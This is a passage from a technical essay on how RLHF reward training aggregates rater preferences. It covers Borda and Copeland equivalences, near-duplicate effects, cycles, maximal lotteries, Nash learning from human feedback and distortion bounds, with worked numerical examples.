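The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response $i$ if it meets every other response once. The right side is the number of wins the response gets on average, which is its Borda score times $K-1$. The fitted model can be wrong about individual pairs, but its predicted total for each response is correct.

A hypothetical response with score $t$ has a predicted number of wins against all $K$ responses of $f(t) = \sum_j \sigma(t - r_j)$, which always rises with $t$. For response $i$, $f(r_i)$ equals its actual total plus one half, because the sum includes a comparison with itself. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, so the two orders are the same.

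If raters always prefer one response to all the others, no finite scores minimise the loss. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) solves this by adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$. The penalty adds $\lambda r_i$ to each response's predicted total. This total still rises with the score, so the order stays the same.

Parts of this result are much older than language models. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo published the equation for predicted and actual wins in 1929 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. They and several later authors assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

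Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions. In one part of the HH dataset, raters chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one. Training a reward model on both parts in effect combines the two criteria by Borda count, and the number of comparisons in each part helps determine how much weight each criterion gets.

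The proof depends on how developers choose the pairs. If the raters compare R with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, R and B get equal rewards. If they compare R with B even more often, B comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

### What pooled training predicts for the five raters

If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for R, 1.24 for B and 0 for G. R's reward is 0.31 higher than B's, so the model predicts that R beats B 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters prefer R to B.

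| Comparison | Raters who agree | Majority label | Prediction after pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R over G | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| B over G | 60% | 100% | 78% |
| B over R | 60% | 100% | 42% |

All three predictions are off by about 18 percentage points. The model predicts too few wins for R against G, and it can match R's total only by predicting too many against B.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. Here, none of the five raters ranks R last, but two rank B last. Halpern and colleagues also mention the classic criticism that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

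Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a lead of 0.31 multiplies the starting model's odds of giving R rather than B by about 21. If the starting model gave B 50 times as often as R, the trained model would still give B more than twice as often. The Borda order therefore ranks responses by how much training promotes them, which can differ from their order by how often the trained model gives them.

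### Majority labels give Copeland's order

If the developer instead replaces each pair's votes with the majority's choice before training, every win share becomes 0 or 1. A response's total is then the number of others it beats by majority, which is its Copeland score. The rest of the proof is unchanged. Training now ranks B first, R second and G third.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this Copeland RLHF and recommend it when several raters label each pair. They prove that if every rater supplies a full ranking, Copeland RLHF always ranks a Condorcet winner first and never reverses a unanimous preference. Their proof, like the Borda one, assumes that each response can have any score.

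Like Copeland's rule, majority labels ignore the size of each majority. With the penalty $\lambda$ at 0.1, B's reward is 1.76 above R's, and R's is 1.76 above G's. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.01 increases both gaps to about 3.4. The strength of the training signal therefore depends on the penalty, or on when the developer stops training, rather than on how many raters agreed. With $\beta$ at 0.1, even the 1.76 gap multiplies the odds of giving B rather than R by more than 40 million, although raters preferred B by only 3–2.

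Many datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt. With one pair, pooled and majority labels favour the same response, and the choice of label affects only the size of the gap between the two responses. With three or more responses per prompt, the choice of label can also change their order.

### When reward training respects majorities

Since pooled training follows Borda's rule, it can rank a Condorcet winner below another response. Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF still works so well because real datasets usually have exactly one rater compare each pair of responses to a prompt. Under this condition the problem can't occur, even if different raters label different pairs and the labels form cycles.

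Under this condition every win share is 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland orders are the same. Xiao and colleagues prove that training then ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and that it reproduces the whole majority order if the pairwise majorities form a consistent order.

Some datasets meet the condition. InstructGPT's rankings cover every pair, usually with one label each, and HH and PRISM have one rater per prompt or pair. But MultiPref, HelpSteer3-Preference and part of Community Alignment have several raters per prompt or pair, so they meet the condition only if the developer first merges the votes on each pair into one label.

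A bigger problem is that only one person labels each pair, so the "majority" is that person's choice. The theorem ensures that training follows the recorded labels, but those can easily differ from what most people prefer. Suppose a developer draws one of the five raters at random for each of the three pairs. R always beats G, and B has a 60% chance of winning each of its two comparisons. B then comes first only 36% of the time and R 40%. In the other 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get equal rewards. If one randomly chosen rater labels all three pairs, B comes first 60% of the time, but the ranking is just that rater's own.

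The theorem also treats each prompt separately, while a reward model learns from thousands of prompts at once. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand prompts, each with a detailed answer, a flawed copy of it and a short answer, and one random rater labels each pair. A network that learns a common score for each type of answer has to fit the average of these labels. Short answers will again beat detailed ones about 60% of the time, and detailed answers will always beat their flawed copies, so the network will again rank the detailed answers first, as Borda's rule does.

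The condition is therefore a weak explanation for RLHF's success. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the respect for majorities "largely incidental", because it results from developers saving money on labels. Another possible explanation is that Borda and majority orders often agree, as they do in any population that follows a Mallows model.

### Near-duplicate responses

The five-rater example shows that a flawed copy of R can raise R above B. A copy can also change the order when raters are evenly split between it and the original. Suppose the model generates such a copy by paraphrasing B. Adding it to the comparisons reduces R's lead from 0.31 to 0.11. A second paraphrase removes the lead, and a third puts B ahead by 0.07, even though the paraphrases add no information about what people want.

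A short calculation explains these changes. Let $w_R$, $w_B$ and $w_G$ be the shares of the sampled responses that are versions of R, B and G. If a response's Borda score is its average win share against a randomly sampled response, R's score minus B's is

$$0.4\,w_G - 0.1\,(w_R + w_B)$$

R comes first only if more than a fifth of the sampled responses are versions of G. Two extra copies of B reduce G's share to exactly one fifth, which produces the tie.

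Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed a formal test for this problem in 2025, which Halpern and colleagues summarise. When a new response is added that is very similar to an existing one, a robust method should give the two nearly equal rewards and barely change existing rewards. The gap between the two rewards and the changes to existing rewards should both approach zero as the new response becomes more similar to the existing one. Standard Bradley–Terry training fails the test.

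Their remedy is to weight each response by how distinctive it is. The method represents responses as points in a space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the share of randomly drawn points in this space that are closer to it than to any other response. Near-copies divide a region between them, so a new paraphrase of B takes most of its weight from the existing versions of B. The method multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses. Training with this loss and a penalty on large scores passes the test, provided that win shares change smoothly across the space.

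That condition can fail for the copies that matter most. If G differs from R by one wrong number in a long answer, most text representations will place the two close together, even though every rater prefers R. The result also depends on the space, because R still finishes ahead of B if G's region contains more than a fifth of the total. Developers must decide which differences between responses count as large, although they no longer have to find every duplicate.

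### When a reward model overrules every rater

So far, we have assumed that each response can have any score. A real reward model calculates all its scores from one set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can make the model contradict a preference that every rater shares.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a construction that, in its simplest form, has three raters judging responses on two features, say detail and warmth. Two raters care only about detail and the third only about warmth. The reward model gives each feature one weight and adds the weighted features together.

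| Response | Detail | Warmth | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | just above 0 | just above 0 | just below 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1.52 | −2.04 | about 0.52 |
| Z | 1.88 | −2.75 | about 0.88 |

No rater dislikes either feature, and all three prefer W to X because W has slightly more of both. But the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are close to −1 for both features, so X gets the higher reward.

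The negative weights fit the other comparisons well. The two raters who like detail outvote the third on Y and Z, so these responses need positive rewards, and Z needs a higher one than Y. Both responses have a lot of detail, but their lack of warmth is greater still, so penalising detail and warmth gives them positive rewards, which happen to fit the votes as well as any rewards could. W and X are so similar that their rewards are nearly equal in any case, so reversing their order adds almost nothing to the loss.

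The error becomes serious when the reward model scores new responses. A response that scores 1 on both detail and warmth would get a reward of about −2, although every rater prefers it to X. Reinforcement learning would then steer the language model away from both features.

A more flexible reward model would get this example right, but Hollender and Kraiczy construct other examples in which it fails. They prove that the failure is possible for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the size of the network's parameters is suitably limited. The polynomial examples need more responses as the degree rises, from four for the linear model to 112 for degree ten. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the kind of network that language models use. Their examples don't show how often such reversals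 happen in practice.

Large groups of raters rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is better than another on all three could still get a lower reward.

#### Choosing better comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy also look for a remedy in the training data. Each comparison has a direction (the mix of features that distinguishes the two responses) and a length (how far apart they are). In the example, all the long comparisons point almost the same way, towards more detail and less warmth, so the data provide very little information about a response that has more of both.

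A linear reward model provably never reverses a unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two raters weigh the features differently. With such data, the loss from each rater's labels depends only on the overall size of the model's weights and on how closely they point in the same direction as the rater's own. If the model gave a low reward to a change that every rater wanted, turning its weights towards that change could bring them closer in direction to every rater's at once. That would reduce the loss, so the original weights could not have minimised it.

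Both requirements on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail when the differences are evenly spread in direction but vary in length. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences before calculating the loss. Covering all directions is harder, and may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and applies only to linear models.

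Even ideal data don't make this kind of training follow majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should. If 51% of raters favor one set of weights and 49% another, following the majority on every comparison would mean adopting the first set completely, and a shift of two percentage points would replace it with the second. The same shift would change a compromise between the groups only slightly.

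### Repairing an AI judge's cycles

Some systems compute a consensus before training instead of leaving it to the loss. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with an AI judge that writes out its reasoning before choosing between two responses. A common way to get rewards from such a judge is to compare each response with a reference answer and use the judge's probability of preferring the response as the reward. After written reasoning, however, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so the rewards hardly distinguish one good response from another. In a related test with a judge that rated responses one at a time, only 11.7% of the probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9.

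RRC uses the judge only to rank responses. In the first version, the language model writes eight responses to a prompt and the judge compares all 28 pairs. Each response gets a reward of 0.1 for every other response it beats. In the second version, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" answers from a reference model, and the reward depends on how many anchors the response beats.

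The judge's choices in the first version can form cycles. Suppose Wang and colleagues ask it about each pair eight times, and it prefers a to b by 8 to 0, b to c by 6 to 2, and c to a by 5 to 3. Each response beats one other, so all three get the same reward. The training algorithm learns from differences within the group, so it learns nothing from these three responses. RRC resolves such cycles with a heuristic for finding the Kemeny ranking:

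1. Find the undecided pair with the largest margin of votes.
2. Fix that pair in the majority's order, along with any others that now follow from it.
3. Repeat until every pair has an order, ignoring any majority that would create a cycle.

In the example, the heuristic fixes a above b, then b above c. Together these imply a above c, so the heuristic ignores the 5–3 vote for c over a. The rewards for a, b and c become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

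This procedure is essentially ranked pairs, the rule that OpenAssistant used. With three responses it gives the Kemeny ranking, but with more it sometimes gives a different one. A heuristic was not really necessary, because an exact search is quick for eight responses.

The votes all come from one judge, so the consensus is between that judge's repeated answers. Treating contradictions between those answers as errors is therefore reasonable, but the ranking will still contain any bias the judge shows consistently.

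Wang and colleagues want the gaps between rewards to reflect the gaps in quality, but a repaired ranking can't do this. Neighbouring responses in the ranking always get rewards 0.1 apart, whether the judge was nearly undecided between them or voted 8 to 0. The training algorithm then divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, the top response always ends up 1.53 standard deviations above the average and the bottom one 1.53 below, so eight nearly identical answers produce as strong a signal as eight very different ones.

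#### How much the Kemeny step adds

The headline result is an increase from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4. The 41.3% comes from the anchor version, which doesn't use the Kemeny step at all. These are the scores with an 8-billion-parameter judge and a language model that reasons before answering:

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | Kemeny step |
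|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability | 35.8% | No |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | No |
| Wins within the group, eight votes per pair | 40.0% | Yes |
| Anchors beaten | 39.4% | No |
| Anchors beaten, eight votes per pair | 41.3% | No |

More than half of the total gain comes from counting wins instead of using probabilities, and extra computation doesn't explain it. In a test with a smaller judge, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as RRC. It scored 32.8% at best, compared with 36.4% for wins within the group and 35.8% for anchors.

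Wang and colleagues introduced the repeated votes and the Kemeny step together, so the increase from 38.7% to 40.0% reflects both changes. When they tested the Kemeny step separately, it added 0.6 points on AlpacaEval2 with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with the larger one. On MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, it added 1.3 and 1.5 points respectively.

All four differences favour the Kemeny step, but they are small. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If removing the step reduces 40.0% by 1.9 points, eight votes per pair without it would score 38.1%, below the 38.7% for a single vote. More votes should not make the ranking worse, so chance differences between training runs may be about as large as the effect. The RRC results are therefore good evidence for training on comparisons, but only weak evidence that repairing cycles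 helps.

### Keeping only the order that judges support

*RewardAnything* trains a reward model to follow a written principle, such as a preference for clear and concise language. Four AI judges rank the responses to a prompt according to the principle. The method keeps only the longest order that enough judges agree on, where enough might mean three of the four.

For the five raters, a threshold of three gives B, R, G, the same order as Kemeny's and Copeland's rules. A threshold of four gives only R above G, because no order that includes B has enough support. The reward model would then learn nothing from this prompt about B, the only response whose position the raters disagree on. The method also resolves a cycle among three responses by dropping at least one of them.

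The project used this method for its benchmark and a similar one for its training data. For the benchmark, two people also checked each consensus ranking, and the project kept only those that both accepted. The training data, which had no human check, used 150 other principles and different prompts. It contained about 4,000 consensus rankings with 173,000 pairs.

These totals give some idea of how much the method removed. The benchmark has about 32 pairs per ranking, which corresponds to eight or nine of the original ten responses. The training data have about 43 pairs per ranking. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so if those prompts also started with ten, nearly all the responses were kept. In that case, either the judges agreed much more on the training data or the threshold was lower. The description of the training data doesn't give a threshold.

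The finished 8-billion-parameter model ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly on the project's own benchmark, versus 71.3% for the model it started from. The benchmark's answers come from a similar consensus of AI judges, so part of the gain could reflect learning those judges' habits. The model also had the highest score of those tested, 86.4%, on RM-Bench, which other researchers built.

The project's ablation tests did not measure the value of the consensus step. Training without the written principles reduced accuracy to 67.4%, and splitting the rankings into separate pairs reduced it to 73.2%. The second result suggests that whole rankings are useful for training, but it doesn't show that they need to come from more than one judge. A direct test would compare models trained on the filtered consensus, on a Kemeny ranking of all the responses and on one judge's ranking.

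### Weighting prompts by dispersion

An older method, *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), changes how strongly each prompt affects training. Because people agree more about the answer to a sum than about the best city to live in, it gives each prompt its own Mallows dispersion $\phi(x)$ and multiplies the score gap in the DPO loss by $-2\log\phi(x)$. A dispersion of 0.61 makes this factor 1, which gives ordinary DPO. At 0.9 the factor is 0.21, so the prompt has much less influence early in training.

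If a prompt has conflicting labels and training continues until the loss stops falling, the effect reverses. With a 60–40 split, ordinary DPO settles at a score gap of 0.41, but with a factor of 0.21 the gap has to reach 1.92 before the model predicts the same split. The method treats the close vote as noise around a clear central ranking, so it favours the majority's response more strongly than ordinary DPO does. A developer who thinks the split reflects different tastes would probably not want this.

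MallowsPO never computes a central ranking, despite its name. Chen and colleagues represent rewards as ranks and train directly on pairs, which avoids the search that Kemeny's rule requires. They offer one version based on Kendall tau distance and another based on squared differences in rank. The factor above belongs to the squared version, whose central ranking is the Borda order.

Chen and colleagues also estimate dispersion without using raters. They use the entropy of the language model's predictions, which is high when many different next words are plausible. It is lower for a question about the capital of Kentucky than for one about overcoming a fear. But raters may agree on which of two poems is better even though a poem can begin in many ways, and the method would then give that comparison too little weight. It would give a political question too much weight if raters disagree strongly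 about it but the model has learnt a stock answer.

Chen and colleagues report that adding their method to other training methods raised a Llama 3 model's win rate by nearly two percentage points. Developers with several labels per prompt could instead estimate dispersion from the raters' actual disagreement.

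## Checking for cycles and lost strength of preference

Even a model that reproduces its target order perfectly loses some of what the raters reported. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, every possible order contradicts at least one of those majorities. An order also doesn't record how strongly raters prefer one response to another. Developers can use the votes they already have to measure how much an order contradicts majority preferences, but they usually have to ask raters different questions to measure strength of preference.

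### How much of a vote is cyclic

Suppose nine raters compare three responses. They prefer a to b by 6 to 3, b to c by 7 to 2 and c to a by 5 to 4. Four misreporting raters produced the same counts in the earlier Kemeny example. The Kemeny ranking is a, b, c. A developer who sees only that ranking can't tell whether the cycle was a minor inconsistency or the main pattern in the votes.

HodgeRank, a method that Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye published in 2011, separates the two parts. Write $m_{ij}$ for the margin between two responses, which is the number of raters who prefer $i$ to $j$ minus the number who prefer $j$ to $i$. The method gives each response a score $s_i$ and splits every margin into a difference between scores and a remainder:

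$$m_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij}$$

It finds the scores that minimize the sum of the squared remainders. When the same number of raters judge every pair, a response's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of responses. Response a has margins of +3 and −1, so its score is 2/3. Response b has margins of −3 and +5, so its score is also 2/3. Response c has margins of −5 and +1, so its score is −4/3.

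| Pair | Margin | Difference between scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| b over c | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| c over a | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Sum of squares | 35 | 8 | 27 |

The remainder is a three-vote lead for each option over the next one in the cycle. It makes up 27 of the 35 units of squared margin, or 77%, and no set of scores can represent it.

These scores are Borda counts on a different scale. Responses a and b tie with 10 wins each in individual comparisons, and c has 7. Training on pooled labels follows the Borda order, so it would give a and b equal rewards, although six of the nine raters prefer a to b.

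Noise also produces cycles, so the cyclic share should be compared with the share expected from noise alone. If the margins were independent noise, on average a third of the squared margin would be cyclic with three responses. With 16 responses, seven eighths would be, because just 15 score differences must fit 120 margins. Random rankings produce weaker cycles than random comparisons, since no single ranking contains a cycle.

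The nine raters' cycle is stronger than random rankings would normally produce. Any full ranking agrees with either one or two of the three statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". The winning counts of 6, 7 and 5 add up to 18, so if all nine raters submitted full rankings, each ranking must agree with exactly two. The chance that nine random rankings would all agree with the same number of these statements is 1 in 256.

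But the majority cycle depends on a single vote. If one rater switched from b, c, a to b, a, c, response a would beat both others and the cycle would disappear, while the cyclic share would fall only to 47%. Counting majority cycles can therefore mislead when some majorities are narrow, so the cyclic share is a useful second measure.

Both measures also depend on which pairs the developer compares. Nemotron 3 Nano's circle of 16 responses gives 16 comparisons and 15 score differences, so it can reveal only a cycle that passes through all 16 responses. A cycle among three of them would go unnoticed because the judge never compares all three pairs.

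### How often cycles occur

Most of the available figures are for AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found cycles within a single judge's verdicts at rates of 4.7% to 15.3%. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three, so these judges were far from random but not reliably consistent.

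*ELSPR* (2025) gives two reasons for such cycles. If the answers are almost equally good, the judge can't reliably tell them apart. Repeating each comparison and repairing the cycles that remain, as RRC does, is then reasonable. The other reason is that the answers may have different strengths. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities:

| Answer | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
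|---|---|---|---|
| First | best | middle | worst |
| Second | worst | best | middle |
| Third | middle | worst | best |

The second answer beats the first on vividness and richness, the third beats the second on rigour and richness, and the first beats the third on rigour and vividness. More votes from this judge would only confirm the cycle. To get a ranking, the developer has to decide how much each quality matters.

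*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds a similar pattern in language models' own choices between items. In nearly all the cases it tested, the choices were more cyclic than sampling noise would explain. The paper accounts for these cycles by treating a model as a mixture of several consistent orderings, any of which may determine a given answer. An averaged ranking can therefore look stable even when individual answers follow quite different orderings.

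Other published cycles show only that cycles are possible. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated performance measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters and found cycles among language models in 51 of 57 subjects on MMLU, a test of knowledge. But it counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any three of the six measures. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples by switching criteria from one pair to the next, for instance from honesty to helpfulness. It selected these examples because they were cyclic, so they can't be used to estimate how common cycles are.

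None of these figures describes groups of human raters. Many preference datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt, and a single pair can't form a cycle. The closest evidence comes from polls on other subjects. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17% of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% with at least 100 and 1.2% with at least 300. Many cycles in small groups are probably sampling noise, so projects with three to five raters per prompt will probably see more of them than large surveys do.

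### What theory predicts

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, assuming no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if there is no majority cycle. It also shows that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so a developer with 16 responses only needs to check the 560 possible sets of three.

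The estimated probability of a cycle among three responses depends on the assumptions made about raters. Liu and colleagues randomly chose what share of raters held each of the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. If each rater instead picks a ranking at random, the probability is 5.6% with three raters and approaches 8.8% as the number of raters grows. On most prompts, real raters agree more than these assumptions imply, so they should produce fewer cycles.

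As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, and a Condorcet winner becomes less likely. With three raters, the probability of a Condorcet winner is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves it.

Liu and colleagues prove these results for random rankings and for the more general Luce model, in which better responses have larger weights. Each rater in that model builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will usually fail to capture human preferences.

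That conclusion is too strong for a large population. Under the Luce model, the share of all raters who prefer one response to another is the preferred response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, so one set of scores fits the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear because a fixed number of raters ranks more and more responses, many of them nearly equal. The theorem is therefore a reason to be careful with small panels, but it doesn't show that populations have cyclic preferences.

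A cycle also matters less if it doesn't affect which response is best. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so a developer who needs only the top response can ignore the cycle.

### Maximal lotteries

When no response beats all the others, a developer can train the model to vary its answer. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ such that a response drawn from it does at least as well, on average, as any other response $j$:

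$$\sum_i p_i\, m_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } j$$

Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in the 1980s. A maximal lottery is the solution of a game in which two players each pick a response and the winner scores the margin between the two responses. With a cycle of three, as in rock-paper-scissors, any predictable choice can be beaten, so both players choose at random.

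For the nine raters, the lottery has to break even against each response:

- Against a, it loses 3 whenever it picks b and gains 1 whenever it picks c, so $p_c = 3p_b$.
- Against b, it gains 3 from a and loses 5 from c, so $3p_a = 5p_c$.
- Against c, it loses 1 from a and gains 5 from b, so $p_a = 5p_b$.

The solution is 5/9 for a, 1/9 for b and 3/9 for c. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response b gets the lowest probability even though it ties for first under Borda's rule, because it loses clearly to a, which has the highest.

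If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier example with five raters, it would always pick B, whether or not G, the flawed copy of R, is included. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for model training partly for this reason. They also cite a proof that no other rule meets the conditions in Arrow's theorem once those conditions are restated for lotteries.

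### Nash learning from human feedback

Language models already give different responses with different probabilities, so they can learn a lottery. Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method for this called Nash learning from human feedback. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a rater would prefer one response to another. A preference model can represent cycles because it doesn't give each response its own score.

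Training then becomes a game between two language models, and the winner is the one whose response raters would prefer. The goal is a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In practice, a model usually plays against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the solution for each prompt is the maximal lottery.

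With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the solution satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\beta}$$

where $P(y \succ \pi)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to a response from the trained model itself. The formula resembles the one for reward training, with a win probability in place of the score. If the starting model gives the three responses equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the results for the nine raters are:

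| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| Nash learning with penalty | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| Reward training with penalty | 50% | 50% | under 1% |

The penalty moves Nash learning well away from the maximal lottery and even gives b more probability than c. Reward training leaves c with almost no probability, although a majority prefers c to a. Part of this contrast comes from scale. Win probabilities differ less than Bradley–Terry scores, so the same $\beta$ restrains Nash learning more.

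### The costs of a lottery

A user who asks the same question twice may get different answers. This could help when people want story ideas, but few would accept it for medical advice. Any single answer is also open to the objection that a majority would have preferred another.

Gaining a vote can lower a response's probability. Suppose the raters judge each pair separately and a's lead over b grows from 6–3 to 7–2, with the other counts unchanged. The lottery now assigns probability 5/11 to both a and c, so a's probability has fallen from 56% to 45%.

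Training is harder too. If a model mostly gives a, the best reply is c. The best reply to c is b, and the best reply to b is a, so a model that learned only to beat its latest version could cycle forever. The penalty helps because the game with a penalty has exactly one equilibrium, as Halpern and colleagues note, but training still has to reach it. The method also depends on pairwise comparisons, which slow training.

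Halpern and colleagues also point out that exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery but near-copies can, however close they are. The effect can be large. Suppose five of nine raters prefer response P to response Q, so the lottery always gives P. The language model then writes P′, a lightly edited version of P:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | P′, P, Q |
| 1 | P, Q, P′ |
| 4 | Q, P′, P |

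P still beats Q by 5 to 4, but Q beats P′ by 5 to 4 and P′ beats P by 8 to 1, which makes a cycle. The lottery now picks Q 7/9 of the time and P and P′ 1/9 of the time each. One rater who prefers P to Q prefers Q to the edited version, and Q went from never being picked to being picked most of the time. Developers who use lotteries still need to watch for near-duplicates, especially when the votes between the leading responses are close.

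Liu and colleagues describe the variety that Nash learning produces as a way to preserve minority preferences. But their theorem implies that, without a penalty, this variety appears only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 60% of raters prefer one of two responses, the lottery never gives the response that the other 40% prefer, so Nash learning is not a general solution when groups of raters have opposed preferences.

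### Why win shares hide strength of preference

Suppose response y wins 60% of its comparisons with a rival. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every rater might prefer y by 0.405 on the logistic scale, which gives each of them a 60% chance of choosing y. In that case, people are better off with y on average.

Alternatively, four fifths of the raters might prefer y by 1.10 and the other fifth might oppose it by 10. Raters in the larger group choose y 75% of the time and those in the smaller group almost never do, so y again wins 60%. But the average gap is now

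$$0.8 \times 1.10 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.12$$

so people are better off on average with the rival. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind can't settle which population the raters came from, because both produce the same win share.

The information disappears because the logistic curve flattens. A rater with a gap of 5 already votes the same way more than 99% of the time, so widening the gap to 10 hardly changes the votes. Halpern and colleagues state more generally that unless the probability of choosing a response rises in a straight line with the gap, win shares can't reliably identify the response with the higher average utility, even when there are only two responses.

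Maximizing average utility is only one possible goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving people badly off would choose the first. Win shares often don't provide enough information to make that choice either.

### Distortion

Developers can't always find the best response from win shares, but they can limit how far their choice falls short of it. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of what a rule picks. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility.

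In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), each rater gives every response a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y)))$. The larger $\eta$ is, the more reliably raters choose the response with higher utility. If a rater would choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6.

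Some indecision among raters helps show how strong their preferences are. If raters always chose the response they liked more, a bare majority with a tiny preference could outvote a large minority with a strong one, and the votes would look the same as if everyone cared equally. Borda's rule has infinite distortion under that older assumption. When raters with weak preferences sometimes vote the other way, their votes partly cancel out, so the win share contains some information about strength.

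It still gives weak preferences too much weight. The logistic curve is steepest where the gap is zero, so a small gap moves the win share more per unit of utility than a large one. For the smallest gaps compared with the largest, the ratio is

$$D = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.34 when $\eta$ is 4.6. Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below $D$ if each rater makes only one comparison and there are many responses.

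The proof uses a population whose votes contain no information. For example, a tenth of the raters might value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and the others at about 0.048. With $\eta$ at 4.6, every pair splits 50–50, because the few raters who strongly prefer the special response offset the many who slightly prefer the others. The special response has an average utility of 0.1, compared with 0.043 for each of the others, but no rule can identify it from the votes.

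#### Bounds for lotteries and for Borda

Maximal lotteries achieve the best possible guarantee, $D$, and the proof is short. If $U$ is average utility and $p(x \succ y)$ is the win share of $x$ over $y$, the shape of the logistic curve implies

$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{4}\left(U(x) - \frac{U(y)}{D}\right)$$

A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any response, including the one with the highest average utility. If we substitute the lottery for $x$ and that response for $y$, the left side is at least zero, so the lottery's average utility is at least $1/D$ of that response's.

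A Borda winner might lose to the best response, so the proof of its distortion bound needs two steps. The winner does at least as well as a typical response, so its utility is at least $1/D$ of the typical response's. Comparing the winner's Borda score with the best response's score introduces a second factor of $D$, so the distortion is at most $D^2$. Gölz and colleagues also show that Borda's distortion is always greater than $D$. When raters are very decisive, it is at least about $\eta$, roughly twice the best possible guarantee.

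With $\eta$ at 4.6, a maximal lottery always achieves at least 43% of the best average utility. Borda's rule, and therefore reward training without a penalty, guarantees only 18%. These are worst cases, and either method may do much better on ordinary prompts.

The same bounds apply to leaderboards that fit Bradley–Terry scores, such as Chatbot Arena. Gölz and colleagues note that the top model could be considerably less useful on average than another listed model. The fitted scores also depend on which pairs people compare, so Gölz and colleagues are concerned that the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

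### What the penalty for drift changes

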